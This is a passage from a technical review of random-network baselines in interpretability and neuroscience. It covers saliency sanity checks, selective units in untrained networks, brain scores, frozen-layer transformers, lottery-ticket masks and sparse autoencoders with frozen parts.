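This defence is strongest for partial randomization. It doesn't explain the clear picture that Nie and colleagues obtained with guided backpropagation on a VGG-16 whose layers were all random. The blurring test also has a weakness. Removing an object's outline may hurt almost any classifier, so a map of edges could score well without reflecting how this particular classifier works. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that altered images are an imperfect criterion. They accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation, and they recommend using the randomization test only to detect whether there is an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

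*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measures with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes after full randomization. This keeps noise from improving a map's score merely by making it dissimilar, but a rise in complexity is also ambiguous. Guided backpropagation recovers more background detail from a random VGG-16 than from a trained one, so its map could become more complex while still ignoring the chosen class.

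### What failing and passing license

If a saliency map looks the same after all the learned weights are randomized, the original map is not evidence of what the network learned about that image. This result applies only to the images and layers tested, as the espresso example shows, and the map may still mark pixels that matter, though an edge detector can do that too. A researcher who wants to find out whether a classifier has learned a spurious shortcut, or why it confused two classes, needs a method whose output depends on the relevant weights.

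Passing a randomization test shows only that something in the map depends on the weights. Noise can pass, and a method that fails can pass after a small modification. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made gradient × input and LRP pass by comparing the gradients for all the labels and setting some pixels to zero. The maps may have improved, but passing doesn't establish that. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, therefore treats both randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient.

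A method can even pass because the random network's output doesn't respond to changes in the image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tested cascading randomization on 565 ImageNet images and included LIME and KernelSHAP, which hide regions of an image and record how the output changes. Hiding regions no longer changed the output of the fully randomized ResNet-50, so both methods returned a constant map, which the paper counts as zero similarity. A constant map is correct for the random network, but it doesn't show that the trained network's maps are accurate.

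### Transformers and other recent models

Researchers have since extended the test beyond convolutional image classifiers. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied it to object detectors, using both randomized weights and randomized labels. Heap and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders on trained and randomized language models.

On vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, the choice of similarity measure can still reverse the verdict. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps before and after full randomization in a small test (n = 28). Besides rank correlation, it reports cosine similarity, which is 1 for maps with identical proportions, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches, which would be about 0.10 by chance:

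| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's built-in explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM on patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Most of these methods seem to ignore the weights when the maps are compared by cosine similarity, but all six seem to depend on them under rank correlation. The paper relies more on rank correlation because cosine similarity is close to 1 for any two nearly uniform maps, even if their small variations are unrelated. Yet the ranks in a nearly uniform map may also be noise. RISE hides random parts of the image, so two runs on the same trained network would also rank the patches somewhat differently. Repeating the method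 with unchanged weights would show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran cascading randomization on its transformer, HiT, and found that rank correlations were low and ordinary correlations somewhat higher. The paper interprets the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test supports only the weaker conclusion that the regions depend on the model's parameters.

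*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a graph-based weather model's forecasts, randomizes the model's weights with five different seeds. It makes the usual comparison between the trained model's map and the random models' maps, but it also compares each kind of map with the input. The comparisons with the input can reveal whether the trained and random maps resemble each other because both copy the weather data.

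## Face, number and place units in untrained networks, and brain scores

Neuroscientists often name a brain cell after what makes it fire. A cell in a monkey's visual cortex that responds more to faces than to other objects is called a face cell, and a cell in a rat's hippocampus that fires in one part of a room is called a place cell. Interpretability researchers name units in trained networks the same way. But networks with random weights also contain units that meet these definitions. Some researchers think this could help explain how animals might have such cells before they have seen anything, while others conclude that the definitions are too easy to meet.

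### Face units in a random AlexNet

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet's five convolutional layers random weights and showed the network greyscale images of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, 200 of each. Brightness, contrast, size and position were similar across categories. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any non-face category (P < 0.001, uncorrected for the number of units tested).

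The last convolutional layer has 43,264 units. On average over 100 random networks, 250 of them qualified, or 0.58%. The share was only 0.008% in the first layer and grew from layer to layer. To measure how strongly a unit prefers faces, the team used an index from monkey experiments:

FSI = (mean response to faces − mean response to non-faces) / √((σ²_face + σ²_nonface) / 2)

where the σ² terms are the variances of the responses. The team describes the units' average index as comparable to that of monkey face cells. One statistical test found no significant difference between the two groups (P = 0.077), but another, which compares whole distributions, did find one (P = 0.0002).

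The units responded more to intact faces than to scrambled faces or to images that keep a face's texture but not its layout, so they seem to respond to the arrangement of the whole face.

### How selection produces tuned units

An example with invented numbers shows why a random network contains such units. A researcher shows 200 faces and 200 flowers to a layer of 10,000 random units. Each unit's responses to a category have a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between its average responses to faces and flowers has a standard error of √(2/200) = 0.1. To reach P < 0.001, the difference must exceed 0.33.

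If no unit really responds differently to the two categories, about five will still pass the test in favour of faces by chance. Their preference will average zero on new images.

Now suppose that faces share a visual property that flowers lack, such as two dark patches above a light one. Because the weights are random, some units respond a little more to this property and others a little less. Let the true differences between the units' responses to faces and flowers follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The measured differences then have a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.1²) = 0.18, and about 340 units pass. On new images, their preference for faces is about 70% as large as it was at first. Their tuning is real, but the researcher found it by picking units from one end of a bell curve, and the other end contains just as many units that prefer flowers.

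Unlike the dead salmon's voxels, most of the 250 face units that Baek and colleagues found can't be false positives from running too many tests. By chance alone, about 22 of the 43,264 units tested would prefer faces to one other category, and fewer would prefer faces to all the other categories. The 250 units also preferred faces in several sets of new images.

Other categories produce selective units too. In one comparison, the team found 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, 39 had selective units, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. Categories whose images formed tighter clusters in the network's activations tended to have more selective units (r = 0.585). The team concludes that faces may not be special, and that simple, distinctive shapes are more likely to produce selective units.

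### Whether the face units detect faces

Baek and colleagues trained a classifier to separate faces from other objects using the random network's activations. The classifier did about as well with the 465 face units as with all 43,264 units, which shows that the face units carry usable information. However, it learned the task from labelled images, which is possible even with random features.

Detecting faces did not require the face units either. A classifier that used only units selective for other categories was about as accurate as one that used face units, while a classifier that used units with no preference failed. If a unit responds strongly to horns and weakly to everything else, a weak response helps rule out horns, and a classifier can identify faces by combining a few such units.

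Face detection is also an easy task. *Challenging the Classical View* tested an untrained network's features on a harder one, recognizing facial expressions and identities from a viewing angle that the classifier had not seen in training. Accuracy was about 16% for expressions, which is close to chance, and between 6% and 14% for identities.

Training changed the face units' selectivity as well as their number. After training on ordinary ImageNet, which has no face category, the units were less selective on average than in the random network. Adding a face category to the training data raised average selectivity above the random network's, but the trained network still had fewer face units, so a count alone would rank the random network higher.

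### Number units

Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder's *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (2019) reported that a network trained only to recognize objects had units tuned to the number of dots in an image. Each unit responded most to a preferred number and less to numbers further away. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Gwangsu Kim, Jaeson Jang and colleagues found such units without training. They randomly shuffled AlexNet's weights and showed the network patterns of 1 to 30 dots. The patterns came in three sets, each controlling differently for properties such as dot size and total area. The researchers counted a unit as tuned to number if its response depended on the number of dots but not significantly on the set.

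They trace this tuning to units whose activity steadily rises or falls with the number of dots. Suppose one unit's activity rises until there are ten dots and then levels off, while another's stays constant up to ten and then falls. A unit in the next layer that adds the two will respond most to ten dots. Random weights produce many such combinations. The team could also use the number units' responses to judge which of two images contained more dots.

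Xi Zhang and Xiaolin Wu argue in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that Nasr and colleagues used too few images for so many units, and that the same analysis would find number detectors in any random network. They conclude that the analysis is flawed, whereas Kim and colleagues interpret number units in a random network as a possible origin of number sense.

Sample size matters here partly because the criterion requires one effect to be significant and another not to be. With few images, a unit's slight response to dot size may not reach significance, but more images could make it significant and disqualify the unit.

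Number is also hard to separate from other visual properties. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, note that it usually varies together with density and area. No single set of dot patterns can remove all these links. For example, if the total area of the dots is fixed, more dots must mean smaller dots. Using several sets makes it less likely that a unit responds to just one of these properties, but it may still respond to a combination.

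### Place units

Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love extended the argument to navigation in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (2024). They moved a simulated agent around a virtual room and fed its views to object-recognition networks, which have no built-in representation of the room. They mapped each unit's activity over locations and headings, and looked for the patterns neuroscientists use to identify place, border and head-direction cells. Place cells are active when the animal is in one area, border cells when it is near a wall, and head-direction cells when it faces a particular way.

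The networks contained many units of all three kinds, and so did versions with random weights. Nearby locations give similar views, so a random function of the view tends to vary smoothly across the room. It will often peak somewhere, which is enough to make a unit look like a place cell. Views close to a wall also resemble one another, and turning around changes the view, so random units can also respond to walls or to the direction faced.

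The team then tested whether a linear readout needs these units to recover spatial information, such as the agent's location. Even in random networks, the readout could recover this information, and it still could when the team excluded the units that looked most like spatial cells. The title calls such cell types inevitable because they arise in any sufficiently complex network, and superfluous because the information does not depend on them.

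### Innate abilities or loose definitions

KAIST, the South Korean university where the face and number studies were done, presents the number result as evidence that innate functions can emerge from the statistical complexity of layered, one-way connections. Infant monkeys already have cells broadly tuned to faces, and Baek and colleagues propose that random wiring supplies this first, crude tuning, which experience then refines. Random networks would not have to perform well on visual tasks for this to be true, and genes would not have to specify a face detector.

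They found face units across a wide range of weight sizes and with two different weight distributions. An earlier conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), reported them with shuffled weights too, so the result doesn't depend on one way of drawing the weights. The team also acknowledges that convolution is not biologically plausible, and that genes may control where face cells are kept and refined.

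Luo and colleagues accept that such units exist in random networks but doubt that classifying them explains anything. If almost any network contains place units and can work without them, finding place cells in a brain is weak evidence of how it navigates. The face results partly support this objection, since the classifier could detect faces without face units. But they don't rule out the developmental proposal, because a brain could start with random tuning and later come to rely on it. Testing that would require evidence about how animals' neural connections develop and what their behaviour depends on.

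A researcher who claims that a trained network learned its best face unit needs a random baseline, because a random network would probably have a face unit too. The trained unit should be more selective than the best random ones, or the trained network's output should depend on it.

### Brain scores of untrained language models

A brain score measures how well a model's activations predict recordings from a brain. Researchers present the same sentences or images to a model and a person, then fit a linear regression that predicts the recording from the activations. They test the regression on sentences or images left out of the fit by correlating its predictions with the actual recording. Many studies then divide this correlation by an estimate of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the recording.

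In *The Neural Architecture of Language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf, Idan Blank and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. The best trained models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some of the data. Many models also scored well with random weights, and training improved scores by only about 50% on average. Models with higher untrained scores tended to have higher trained scores. The team took this as a sign that architecture contributes to the match with the brain.

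Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the same datasets in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), focusing on one in which people read short passages in an fMRI scanner. The original analysis had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from a passage often fell in different sets. Brain signals change slowly, so recordings of neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. A feature that encoded only closeness in time scored higher than the language models.

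Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together and asked what an untrained model adds to two simple properties, the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. If R² is the share of the recording's variation that a regression predicts, the model's own contribution is

R²(length, position and model) − R²(length and position)

This difference was essentially zero for untrained models. A random transformer can easily represent both properties, because it gives each position in the text its own fixed vector. Its high brain score is therefore not evidence that the architecture computes the way the brain does.

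Length, position and word embeddings without context accounted for most of the trained models' score on this dataset. Representations of word senses and sentence structure added a small amount.

In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network* (2024), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues explain untrained models' scores differently. They tested parts of the transformer separately on five sets of brain recordings, and they credit the way a model splits text into tokens and its use of attention. However, the scores can show that these parts make a model's processing brain-like only if an untrained model predicts something in the recordings that sentence length and position do not.

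Later work also questions what high scores from trained models mean. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), language models predicted brain activity recorded while people listened to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But the differences in score between layers did not correspond to how surprising the words were to the model or how compressed its representations were. The paper concludes that the match is robust but less informative about shared computation than researchers had assumed.

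### Untrained vision models

In vision, an untrained model's brain score depends heavily on its architecture. In *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo* (2025), Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner compared untrained networks with brain recordings from monkeys and humans. Convolutional networks predicted responses in visual cortex much better when they pooled over space and had very many channels. Adding features helped other architectures much less. Pooling and width likewise raised the accuracy of random features in image classification.

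Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found that trained networks predicted activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, the region that contains face cells, much better than untrained ones. They based the predictions on a 50-number summary of each network's response to an image. The average correlation was 0.355 for trained networks and 0.162 for untrained ones. Such a short summary may put untrained networks at a disadvantage if their predictive power depends on having many features.

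The study's main purpose was to find which properties different vision models share. For each model, the team measured how similar its activations were for every pair of 22,248 object photographs. They broke these similarities down into 50 dimensions and gave every image a score on each one. For example, food might score highly on one dimension and round objects on another. They then paired each model's dimensions with those of another model and measured how closely the image scores agreed, correcting for agreement expected by chance. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement.

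The team ran the same analysis on random versions of all 79 distinct architectures in their collection, as well as on image pixels and pure noise:

| Dimensions from | Compared with | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models | Other trained models | 0.196 |
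| Untrained networks | Other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Random networks agree with one another about as much as trained models do, so a dimension shared by many networks isn't necessarily one they all learned. But untrained networks barely match trained ones (third row), which means most of what the trained models share must come from training.

Mahner and colleagues suggest that the random networks' common structure comes from the statistics of the images as they pass through the different architectures. The team compared pixels only with trained models, so we can't tell from that comparison how much of this structure the images already contain.

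In a further test of what random features represent, people labelled dimensions according to whether the highest-scoring images shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. Features from the first layer of an untrained ResNet-50 predicted the dimensions labelled visual, but did no better than chance on the conceptual ones.

The untrained networks' shared structure was also related to human judgements. When people picked the odd one out of three images, random networks predicted their choices with 35.2% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for chance and 43.8% for trained models. Random networks that had more in common with other random networks made better predictions (r = 0.67). When the networks were used to predict activity in the macaque cortex, this relationship was absent among random networks (r = 0.06) but strong among trained ones (r = 0.74).

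## Transformers with frozen random layers that solve algorithmic tasks

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained only a classifier on the output of a random network. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze all the internal layers of a transformer at their random starting weights and trained only the token vectors that enter the model and the matrix that turns its final activations into predictions. The resulting models could add ten-digit numbers and look up items in a list. Some of the models' attention patterns resembled circuits known from fully trained models.

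### Training only the two ends

Zhong and Andreas trained only three of the transformer's matrices, using ordinary gradient descent. The first two contain a vector for each token (the token embeddings) and a vector for each position, and the model adds the token and position vectors to form its input. The third, the unembedding, converts the final activations into a score for each possible next token. They left the attention layers and the MLPs, which process each position separately, frozen at their random values. Their parenthesis model had two layers and a width of 1,024, so each token's vector had 1,024 entries. It had about 90,000 trained weights and 25.2 million frozen ones.

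They used four tasks. In modular addition, the model receives two numbers from 0 to 198 and outputs the remainder of their sum after division by 199. It trains on 95% of all pairs and is tested on the rest. In the needle-in-a-haystack task, the model reads up to 30 markers, each followed by a value, as in "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4", and then one of the markers again. If that marker is "b", the answer is 2. In decimal addition, the model adds two ten-digit numbers written with the last digit first. In parenthesis balancing, it decides whether a sequence of up to 60 parentheses is properly nested. The table gives median test accuracy over ten runs:

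| Model | Modular addition | Needle in a haystack | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, width 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Frozen layers, width 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully trained, width 16 | 97.2% | 12.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Frozen layers, width 16 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 26.6% | 87.3% |
| Fully trained LSTM, width 1,024 | 100% | 99.5% | 53.0% | 100% |

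Zhong and Andreas attribute the 92.3% to imperfect training settings, so it is not evidence that frozen layers are better. The modular addition results show that frozen layers need much more width. Two of the tasks depend on attention. When Zhong and Andreas replaced attention with a plain sum over earlier tokens, a model of width 512 reached only 18% on the needle task and 26% on decimal addition. It still reached 97% on parentheses, where a running count gets most answers right.

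Training only the unembedding gives a random-features model like those used on images. It did poorly, with an accuracy of 17.7% on the needle task, 27.3% on decimal addition and 0.4% on new modular sums, where guessing gives 0.5%. A linear probe on these random layers would therefore have found almost no sign of the answers. Training only the input tables was enough for every task except modular addition, where accuracy on new sums was 1.2%. On the other tasks, the random layers could do most of the computation once the input was suitably encoded.

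### Familiar circuits in random layers

Fully trained transformers often solve the needle task with an induction head, an attention circuit with two steps. In the first layer, each value attends to the marker before it and copies that marker's identity. In the second layer, the final marker attends to the position that carries the same identity and retrieves the value there. Zhong and Andreas found both steps in the attention patterns of a two-layer model with frozen layers.

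A simplified case shows how random weights can match markers. An attention head scores a pair of positions as q · Mk, where q and k are the vectors at the two positions and M is the product of the head's random query and key matrices. In this task the final marker has its own token, separate from the one used in the list, so training can choose its vector freely. For 30 markers, the head needs vectors that satisfy

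qᵢ · Mkⱼ = c if i = j, and 0 otherwise

For each qᵢ, this is a set of 30 linear equations in 1,024 unknowns. If the head has at least 30 dimensions, a random M almost certainly allows a solution, and a large c puts nearly all the attention on the right marker. The real circuit is more complicated because the matching happens in the second layer, but the principle is the same, and the trained vectors encode which markers belong together.

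In the modular addition model, the token vectors form circles when projected onto a few directions, as they do in fully trained models. A circle suits this task because each number a can be placed at angle 2πa/199, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, and sums wrap around at 199 automatically. Training produced the circles, since the token vectors are among the trained weights. The random layers supplied the nonlinear step that combines the two angles.

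### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation subspace selection. Activations of width 1,024 can vary in 1,024 independent directions, but the trained embeddings confine them mostly to a few. Within that small subspace, the random layers already compute something close to the required function, and the unembedding extracts the result. Different embeddings would place the input in a different subspace, where the same layers compute something else.

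To test this, the team measured how much of the variation in the activations lies along the ten directions with the most variation. After the first layer of the modular addition model, the share was 63.6% with frozen layers and 21.5% with full training. The ten most variable units accounted for only 3.3% in the frozen model, so the variation along those ten directions is spread over many units. On the needle task, however, the ten directions accounted for 30.0% of the variation with frozen layers and 83.5% with full training. Low-dimensional activations are therefore not specific to frozen layers, and we can't tell from these measurements alone whether such activations cause the success.

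In a second experiment, Zhong and Andreas varied the number of dimensions directly by generating small random transformers of different widths. They trained a larger random transformer to imitate each one's outputs, adjusting only its embeddings. The error rose sharply as the imitated model's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32, and training all of the larger transformer's parameters worked much better. This fits subspace selection, since a wider model can use more dimensions. The researchers also showed mathematically that small subspaces suffice for the four algorithmic tasks. Modular addition, for example, needs at most six dimensions.

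*Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical guarantee. A random transformer with H heads per layer and L layers can almost surely simulate any transformer of width d with the same numbers of heads and layers, using only a change of input embedding, if its own width is at least of the order of

H^L · d

The factor H^L is 8 for a model with two heads and three layers, but about 9 trillion for one with 12 heads and 12 layers. The theorem therefore offers no useful guarantee for deep models, although a smaller width may be enough in practice.

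*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt of freely chosen vectors can make a fully random transformer compute a kernel estimator (a similarity-weighted average of stored examples), without changing the embedding of every token.

### Memorization, language and depth

Frozen layers are much less useful when the task has no simple rule. Zhong and Andreas assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each of 262,144 pairs of numbers and trained models of width 128 to memorize the assignments. The fully trained model got 80.5% right and stored 2.88 bits per trained weight, while the model with frozen layers got 4.5% right and stored 0.41 bits. The random layers were no more likely to contain this table than any other table, so the embeddings had to store it.

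Language modelling combines memorization with rules. The team trained models on TinyStories, which contains simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The best loss was 1.35 with full training and 2.64 for a frozen model of width 512. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 4 and 14 equally likely tokens, respectively. A fully trained model of width 32 roughly matched the frozen model's loss with 0.7 million trained weights, compared with about 10 million in the frozen model. The frozen model's stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic, but made little sense.

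Adding layers did not help. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) tested decimal addition with frozen layers and found that accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 23.5% with eight. They offer an explanation based on their finding that the vectors of different tokens became more alike as models got deeper. Cho and Saul's kernel formula predicts a similar effect in stacks of random ReLU layers. If tokens become hard to tell apart, the unembedding's input contains little information about the right output.

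*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen, pretrained layers from the language model Gemma 4 with six random layers of the same width. The Gemma layers did better at copying, addition and predicting a cellular automaton, a grid that evolves by a fixed rule. On the cellular automaton, the random model's training loss stayed at chance level for 50,000 steps. The study used only two random draws, but it suggests that architecture alone does not explain why pretrained layers are useful.

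### Which abilities need trained attention

Dong and colleagues froze different parts of a transformer to find out which ones need training. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which positions a head attends to, and the value matrix determines what it copies from them. In one variant, they froze random query and key matrices and trained everything else. In another, called MixiT, they replaced the attention pattern with a fixed random one that is the same for every input.

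| Task | Fully trained | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random pattern (MixiT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Chains of several lookups | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Decimal addition | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Loss on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web text (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
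| Bits memorized per trained weight | 2.98 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

Retrieval requires attention that depends on the input, but the query and key matrices can stay random. Their scores still depend on the residual stream, and the trained parts of the model can shape that stream so that the random matrices give the right positions high scores. Dong and colleagues found an induction head in this variant too. MixiT can't form one because its attention pattern doesn't depend on the input.

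Freezing the queries and keys still made language modelling somewhat worse, reduced memorization by about a quarter, and made retrieval deteriorate sooner as the lists grew longer. Another variant, with frozen MLPs, solved both lookup tasks almost perfectly but memorized only 1.13 bits per trained weight. Memorization therefore depended more on training the MLPs than on training the queries and keys.

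When a model with frozen random attention scores as well as one with trained attention, the task may be easy for random attention, or training may not have improved the attention much. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026) found that freezing attention at random weights made little difference to models trained from scratch, except on Pathfinder, a task about whether a line connects two dots. It attributes the similar scores to training on labels alone, which often fails to teach attention effectively.

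### Choosing a mask is training

Researchers have also found accurate subnetworks inside random networks without training the weights. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues used gradient descent to learn masks that keep some weights and set the rest to zero. Their largest convolutional network reached 76.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, compared with 78.3% when they trained the weights instead. For this result, they gave every weight in a layer the same size and a random sign, and rescaled the weights that the mask kept.

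In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) extended this to ImageNet. They kept 30% of the weights of a random Wide ResNet-50 and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 of similar size. The full Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1% with trained weights. Yosinski and colleagues had found near-chance accuracy on ImageNet with three or more random layers, so choosing which weights to keep must account for most of the performance.

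Their method gives each weight a score and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Let w be a weight, z the activation it multiplies, and g the rate at which the loss rises with the input to the next unit. With learning rate α, ordinary training and score training make these updates:

w ← w − α · g · z

s ← s − α · g · z · w

The score update is the ordinary weight update multiplied by w. A score therefore rises when ordinary training would push its weight away from zero and falls when it would push the weight towards zero. Both procedures use the same labels and nearly the same gradients, but training the scores selects which weights to use instead of changing their values.

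Zhou and colleagues also concluded, from pruning experiments, that masking is a form of training. They set weights to zero if training had moved them towards zero and returned the others to their starting values. This worked at least as well as the standard method, while the reverse rule did much worse. A random mask, by contrast, left an untrained network performing at chance.

A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can also store about 60 million bits of information, because there are about 2 to the power of 60 million such masks. By comparison, the labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images amount to about 13 million bits.

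With so many masks to choose from, a good one is likely to exist. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that for any ReLU network with bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network of twice the depth very probably contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function. The proof builds each weight of the target network from two paths through a random hidden layer. If σ is the ReLU, then

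wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx)

Each path multiplies two random weights, and the second weights of the two paths must have opposite signs. Suppose w is 0.37 and the random weights are uniform between −1 and 1. About 1% of paths have a product within 0.01 of 0.37, half with a positive second weight and half with a negative one. A layer of 2,000 hidden units therefore contains about ten suitable paths of each kind, and the mask keeps one of each.

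The theorem shows only that a good mask exists. Malach and colleagues showed that finding the best one is computationally hard in general, as is training a network. They also proved that deleting whole units in a network with one hidden layer is no more powerful than using random features. Selecting individual weights can do more because it changes what each unit computes.

Similar results hold for transformers. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues proved that a wide enough random attention layer contains a subnetwork that approximates any given attention layer (*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, 2025). Shen, Yao and colleagues built a translation model that reuses one layer of random weights, with a different mask at each layer (*What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, 2021). With pretrained embeddings, the model achieved 98% of a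 small trained transformer's translation score on one benchmark and 92% of a larger trained transformer's score on another.

Researchers who train a mask to locate a circuit in an existing model face the same problem, because training the mask may itself create the behaviour. *Break It Down* (2023) therefore repeated its mask training on randomly initialized models. If the masks had produced the behaviour there too, it would have meant that the subnetworks' behaviour did not depend on what the original model had learned.

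### What a circuit in frozen layers is evidence of

The induction head in Zhong and Andreas's model is a real mechanism. The model retrieves the right values, and the attention pattern shows how. Training taught the model this task through its embeddings, so unlike the salmon, it isn't a null model for retrieval. In the randomized models of Heap and colleagues, by contrast, the embeddings were not trained to work with the random layers.

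The circuit is therefore evidence that training made use of computation the random layers could already perform, not that it shaped the weights of the attention heads. The frozen layers of the needle model and the modular addition model are random draws from the same distribution, so someone who compared only those layers could not tell which model did which task. Zhong and Andreas conclude that inspecting weight matrices without looking at the model's behaviour on natural inputs may be a fundamentally limited way to understand what it learned.

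Finding an induction head in a fully trained model does not show that training had to build special query and key matrices, since Dong and colleagues' model formed one with random matrices. But their result also doesn't show that ordinary training leaves those matrices essentially random. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training gradually develops the mechanisms available at the start or builds different ones. Researchers could investigate this by tracking a circuit's weights and inputs through training and testing at each stage whether the circuit still works with its weights reset to their starting values.

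## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts on a trained model

Heap and colleagues trained ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used trained language models and held part of the autoencoder at random values while the rest learned. If an autoencoder with a frozen part scores as well as a fully trained one, a high score is poor evidence that the same part learns anything useful when it is trained.

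### What each baseline can still learn

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a model's activation vector x into latent activations z, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

The encoder determines which texts activate a latent, and the function f sets all but a few entries of z to zero. The decoder determines the direction dⱼ that latent j adds to the reconstruction x̂.

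In the frozen decoder baseline, the directions dⱼ keep their random starting values, while the encoder still learns when to use each direction and how strongly. The frozen encoder baseline keeps W_enc random, so each latent responds to a fixed random combination of the model's activations. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the encoder learns freely and each direction can move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at or above 0.8. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has moved too far.

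There are two ways to draw the random starting vectors. One picks directions uniformly. The other measures how the language model's activations vary over 100,000 tokens and draws vectors that vary in the same way. The team used the second method for the frozen decoder because it gave better results. That decoder therefore contains some information about the language model, even though it is never trained.

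The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer language model. Each autoencoder had 73,728 latents for 2,304-dimensional activations and trained on 500 million tokens of web text. The team repeated the comparison on layer 19 of the same model and on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 131,072 latents.

### Which baseline matches on which measure

The table gives layer 12 results for BatchTopK, a design that keeps the largest latent activations across a batch of tokens, here an average of 160 per token. The figures are averages over three runs:

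| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the model's activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. The soft-frozen decoder comes closest to full training and matches a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU design. The frozen decoder leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as full training.

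The auto-interpretability scores are based on 200 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder. Here the score is accuracy on whole texts, half of which activate the latent, so guessing gives 0.5. The abstract compares 0.87 for a baseline with 0.90 for full training. The 0.87 is apparently the score for the soft-frozen decoder, which the body of the paper lists as 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some of the best latents from the restricted autoencoders still had quite abstract descriptions, such as words expressing kindness, or expressions about future events and deadlines.

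Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. In the abstract, 0.69 is the score for the frozen decoder and 0.72 is the score for full training. The soft-frozen decoder scores lower than the frozen one, and its gap to full training doubles when the classifier can use five latents.

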